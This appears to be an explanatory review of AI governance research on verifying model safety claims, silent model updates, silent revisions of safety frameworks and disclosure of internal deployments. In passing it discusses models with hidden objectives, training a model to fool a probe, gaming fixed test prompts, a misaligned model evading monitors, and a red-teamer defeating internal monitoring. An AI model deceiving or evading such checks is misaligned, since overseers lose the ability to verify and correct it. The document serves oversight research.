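The argument is weaker if tests sometimes expose the second model. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. A harmless model always passes her test, and a model with a hidden objective passes 90% of the time. After a pass, the chance of a hidden objective is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.90), or about 9.1%. If a model with a hidden objective passed only half the time, a pass would lower the chance to about 5.3%. A pass can therefore be some evidence that a model has no hidden objective, but to judge how strong that evidence is, the inspector has to know how often a model with one would pass,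 and she can't learn that from the test results alone.

Seth and Sankarapu call assurance "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept that output tests are enough to show that a capability is present or to measure bias. For example, the bank could test for age bias by changing only the ages on past applications.

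They also reviewed 21 laws, treaties and policies, including the AI Act and SB 53, and compared the access to models each seems to presume with the access outside evaluators usually get. They conclude that the two don't fully match in any of their seven main cases. This part of the paper is less solid than the central argument, because they checked only 4 of the 21 against the original legal text and had to judge for themselves what access evaluators ought to be able to get.

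They propose that lawmakers state what tests of outputs can and can't establish, and require different evidence for a claim that something is absent than for a claim about a measurable ability. They also propose that developers that already let outside organisations test models before release let them examine evidence from inside the model.

Seth and Sankarapu describe a pilot for this. A developer would make a specific claim, for example that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. Besides ordinary refusal rates, it would supply:

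- a *linear probe*, a simple formula that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether a prompt is a request of this kind;
- results from *activation patching*, which changes parts of the internal activity to find out which ones the refusals depend on;
- a comparison showing that the relevant activity appeared during safety training and was not there before.

An independent body would set the minimum results in advance. A verifier with a fixed budget would then reproduce the evidence in a sealed computing environment that keeps the model's weights secret, and would publish the outcome even if the evidence failed. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones, although the study's researchers had access that outside verifiers normally lack.

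They discuss the objection that this would replace one kind of weak evidence with another that looks more scientific. A probe may pick up something that accompanies refusals without causing them, and a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe. They reply that agreement between three kinds of evidence would be harder to fake. If the pilot still fails, they think governments should stop demanding claims that nobody can support.

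The pilot is also narrower than the argument behind it. It could show that a model reliably refuses a certain kind of request, but a model could pass and still have a hidden objective unrelated to biological weapons. Verifiers could run it today only on fairly small models, with roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters, because activation patching on the largest models is not yet practical inside a sealed environment.

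### When the name stays and the model changes

Even a perfect test describes only the version of the system that was tested. The developer may later retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions, adjust a safety filter or send some requests to a cheaper model. Abraham and Bucknall call such a change a *silent update* if it materially affects what users see and the developer does not disclose it.

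Customers may not notice the change because the name stays the same. Over 19 months and ten releases, DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for a succession of models. It listed the releases in its public release notes, so a careful customer could have followed the changes. But programs that requested "deepseek-chat" switched to each new model automatically. If the bank had tested for age bias in January, its results might no longer have applied in March.

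To measure how well companies disclose such changes, Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers on 29 questions, worth 37 points in total. The questions covered version names, changelogs, notice before a company retires a model, and whether outsiders can connect safety tests to the model in use. On average, the providers earned 16.4 points, or 44.4% of the maximum.

| What the provider does | Providers |
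|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in its model names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes safety measurements | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a way to keep using one fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Reports safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot that it tested for safety | 1 of 9 |
| Lets an outsider match the model it serves to a published evaluation | 0 of 9 |

Most of these companies test their models and publish the results, so the low scores don't mean they neglect safety testing. But outsiders can't connect the results to the product. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers can request a dated snapshot such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". OpenAI doesn't specify in the card which snapshot produced the results.

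Anthropic came closest. It says it ran the tests in the Opus 4.7 card on the final released snapshot, although some of the results on dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions. But a customer who requests that snapshot has only Anthropic's word that its servers are running it with the same instructions and filters as in the tests.

OpenAI earned the most points, with 23 out of 37 (62.2%). Cohere earned 22 out of a possible 35 (62.9%), because two questions about chatbots did not apply to it. With one more point, OpenAI would have led in both points and percentage. One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so it is unknown how often two scorers would have disagreed.

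The finding that no provider allows a full match is better supported than the ranking, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for exceptions. A full match is technically possible, however. Replicate, a company that runs other developers' models, labels each version with a hash, the same kind of fingerprint that the lender could use to commit to a secret rule. According to Abraham and Bucknall, someone who records the hash during a test can later verify that Replicate is serving an identical version.

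### Which changes a company should report

Laws and codes already refer to "material" or "substantial" changes to a model, but they rarely say how much a model's behaviour has to change. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own duty:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in test scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the model again in full |
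| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move past a threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | New instructions, filters, tools, routing or similar parts | Log and disclose the change by a deadline |

If the developer of the bank's model replaced a safety filter, it would have to disclose the change even if nobody had measured the effect. If the new filter also made the model refuse far more requests, the developer would have to repeat its safety tests. The component trigger is the easiest to apply because a company knows when it has replaced a part. The other two triggers need thresholds, and Abraham and Bucknall offer their numbers only as illustrations.

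A company could also keep its model's answers to the fixed prompts stable while its other answers changed. Abraham and Bucknall suggest replacing the prompts regularly or letting trusted outsiders use secret ones, but they don't expect this to fully solve the problem. They also expect companies to resist the proposal because it would cost money and make it harder to change products quickly.

### Watching a model from outside

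Customers and researchers can check for changes without waiting for a company to report them, by sending a model the same prompts every week and comparing the answers. Suppose a model refused 5 of a researcher's 100 prompts last month and 8 this month. Language models often vary their answers, so the difference could easily be chance. If it refused 50 of 1,000 prompts last month and 80 this month, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so something has probably changed.

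She can't tell what changed. The developer may have retrained the model, changed its instructions or installed a new filter. If the rate stays the same, she knows only that the model refuses about as many of those prompts as before. Its answers to other prompts may still have changed.

The company that owns the model may not allow her to run the test. Six of the nine providers have terms of use that restrict benchmarking or could be used to restrict it. Cohere's terms prohibit it, though Cohere has the highest percentage on the scorecard. The other five prohibit customers from using their models to compete with them, and Abraham and Bucknall think the companies could apply this rule to benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and benchmarking was one of Anthropic's concerns, according to press reports. Abraham and Bucknall propose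 a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research or auditing.

Outsiders can check what a company has published, whether its documents name an exact version, and how its product responds to particular prompts, but not what the company does and leaves unpublished. A company that scores zero for reporting changes may keep excellent internal records, and Abraham and Bucknall say a low score is not evidence of misconduct. Meta, which came last with 8 points, was difficult to assess partly because it restricted access to its service during some of the study.

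### Changes to a company's promises

Developers also revise the safety frameworks in which they promise to test for catastrophic risks and act on the results. Outsiders can study these revisions more fully than they can study a model, because the old and new texts are usually public. In September, Zhu (2026) reported in *Silent Revision* how often companies tell readers what they have changed.

Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and the companies' own accounts of each revision, such as changelogs and blog posts. Seven of the developers had published more than one version. Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions and looked for material changes. A change was material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, strength or consequences, who had to act on it, or what the company had to disclose.

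For each change, Zhu asked what someone would learn from the company's account alone. Suppose a company used to promise that outside experts would test every new model, and now says only that they may do so. If its changelog says that it no longer guarantees outside testing, the company has announced the change. If it says only that it has "updated its approach to outside testing", it has partly announced it. If it doesn't mention outside testing, the change is silent. The companies published accounts of eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes:

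| How the company treated the change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Announced it | 140 | 36% |
| Partly announced it | 134 | 34% |
| Did not mention it | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's headline figure of 64% silent changes combines the last two rows. It excludes xAI, which told its readers the least. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of them.

Among changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened or removed a commitment or moved it to another document. This figure excludes 173 new commitments. If every new commitment counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes. Companies announced 70% of weakenings only partly or not at all, compared with 52% of strengthenings. In one revision, Google DeepMind removed a numerical example, a doubling of the rate of progress, from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and announced that it had "sharpened"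 its definitions of such thresholds. Zhu doesn't claim that companies hide weakenings on purpose, since staff may be more eager to write about what they have added.

The percentages depend on several judgements. A version of Claude did the first round of classification and Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no other person classified the changes independently. Two other Claude models classified a sample of 50 items, and most of their disagreements with Zhu were about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. On that sample, their classifications gave headline rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's. The rate also falls to 49% if Zhu counts changed sections of a framework instead of individual commitments. Under all of these counts, about half of the changes lacked a full announcement.

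Zhu wants the law to require companies to list every material change and its direction. SB 53 requires a company to justify a change, but a company can do that without listing the promises it altered. A company could publish a *redline*, a copy of the new text with every edit marked. Anthropic has done this for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest. Zhu checked one of the redlines and found that it marked all five material changes, while the changelog and version history left readers unaware, or only partly aware, of two. But a redline doesn't show which edits matter, so a reader may have to search hundreds of wording changes to find one weakened promise.

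### Models that developers use themselves

Companies usually publish a system card when they release a model, but their own staff may have used it for months by then. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, April 2026) is a proposal covering models that developers use for sensitive work, such as AI research, producing training data, evaluating other models and maintaining their computer systems. A model with a hidden flaw could insert weaknesses into the company's code or corrupt the data used to train its successors. The proposal also covers publicly available models, since the same model can do more damage with access to a developer's training systems.

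Charnock and colleagues list questions about the models' capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance. They would give priority to four:

- What worrying behaviour does the developer monitor, and how will it respond?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

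Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues leave "significantly" for others to define, but mention one suggestion that developers report whenever a change undermines their earlier argument that their internal use is safe. California already requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but the law doesn't specify these details.

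Companies have reasons to object. If a developer reveals how much computing power it devotes to automated research, it may give away its strategy, and rivals may rush to match it. A detailed description of its monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model avoid detection. Testing internal models regularly also takes time and money. Companies may also stop looking for weaknesses if they have to publish the ones they find.

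Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can publish broad summaries, delay some details, and give the rest to regulators or trusted evaluators in confidence. They point out that companies already publish some of this information, including test results for unreleased models. These are good answers to the concerns about strategy and security, but they leave the public with summaries it can't check. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that these measures also don't remove a company's fear of what a regulator will think.

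Regulators may not be able to check the reports either. A developer could understate the risks, and outsiders can't send test prompts to a model that only the developer's staff can use. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead because their reports create a written record that others can hold against them later, but that record deters them only if someone discovers that a report was misleading.

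Evaluators with inside access are more likely to discover where a system differs from its published description. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR later assessed the risks of internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. SB 53 does not require outside evaluations of this kind, so California developers can refuse them.
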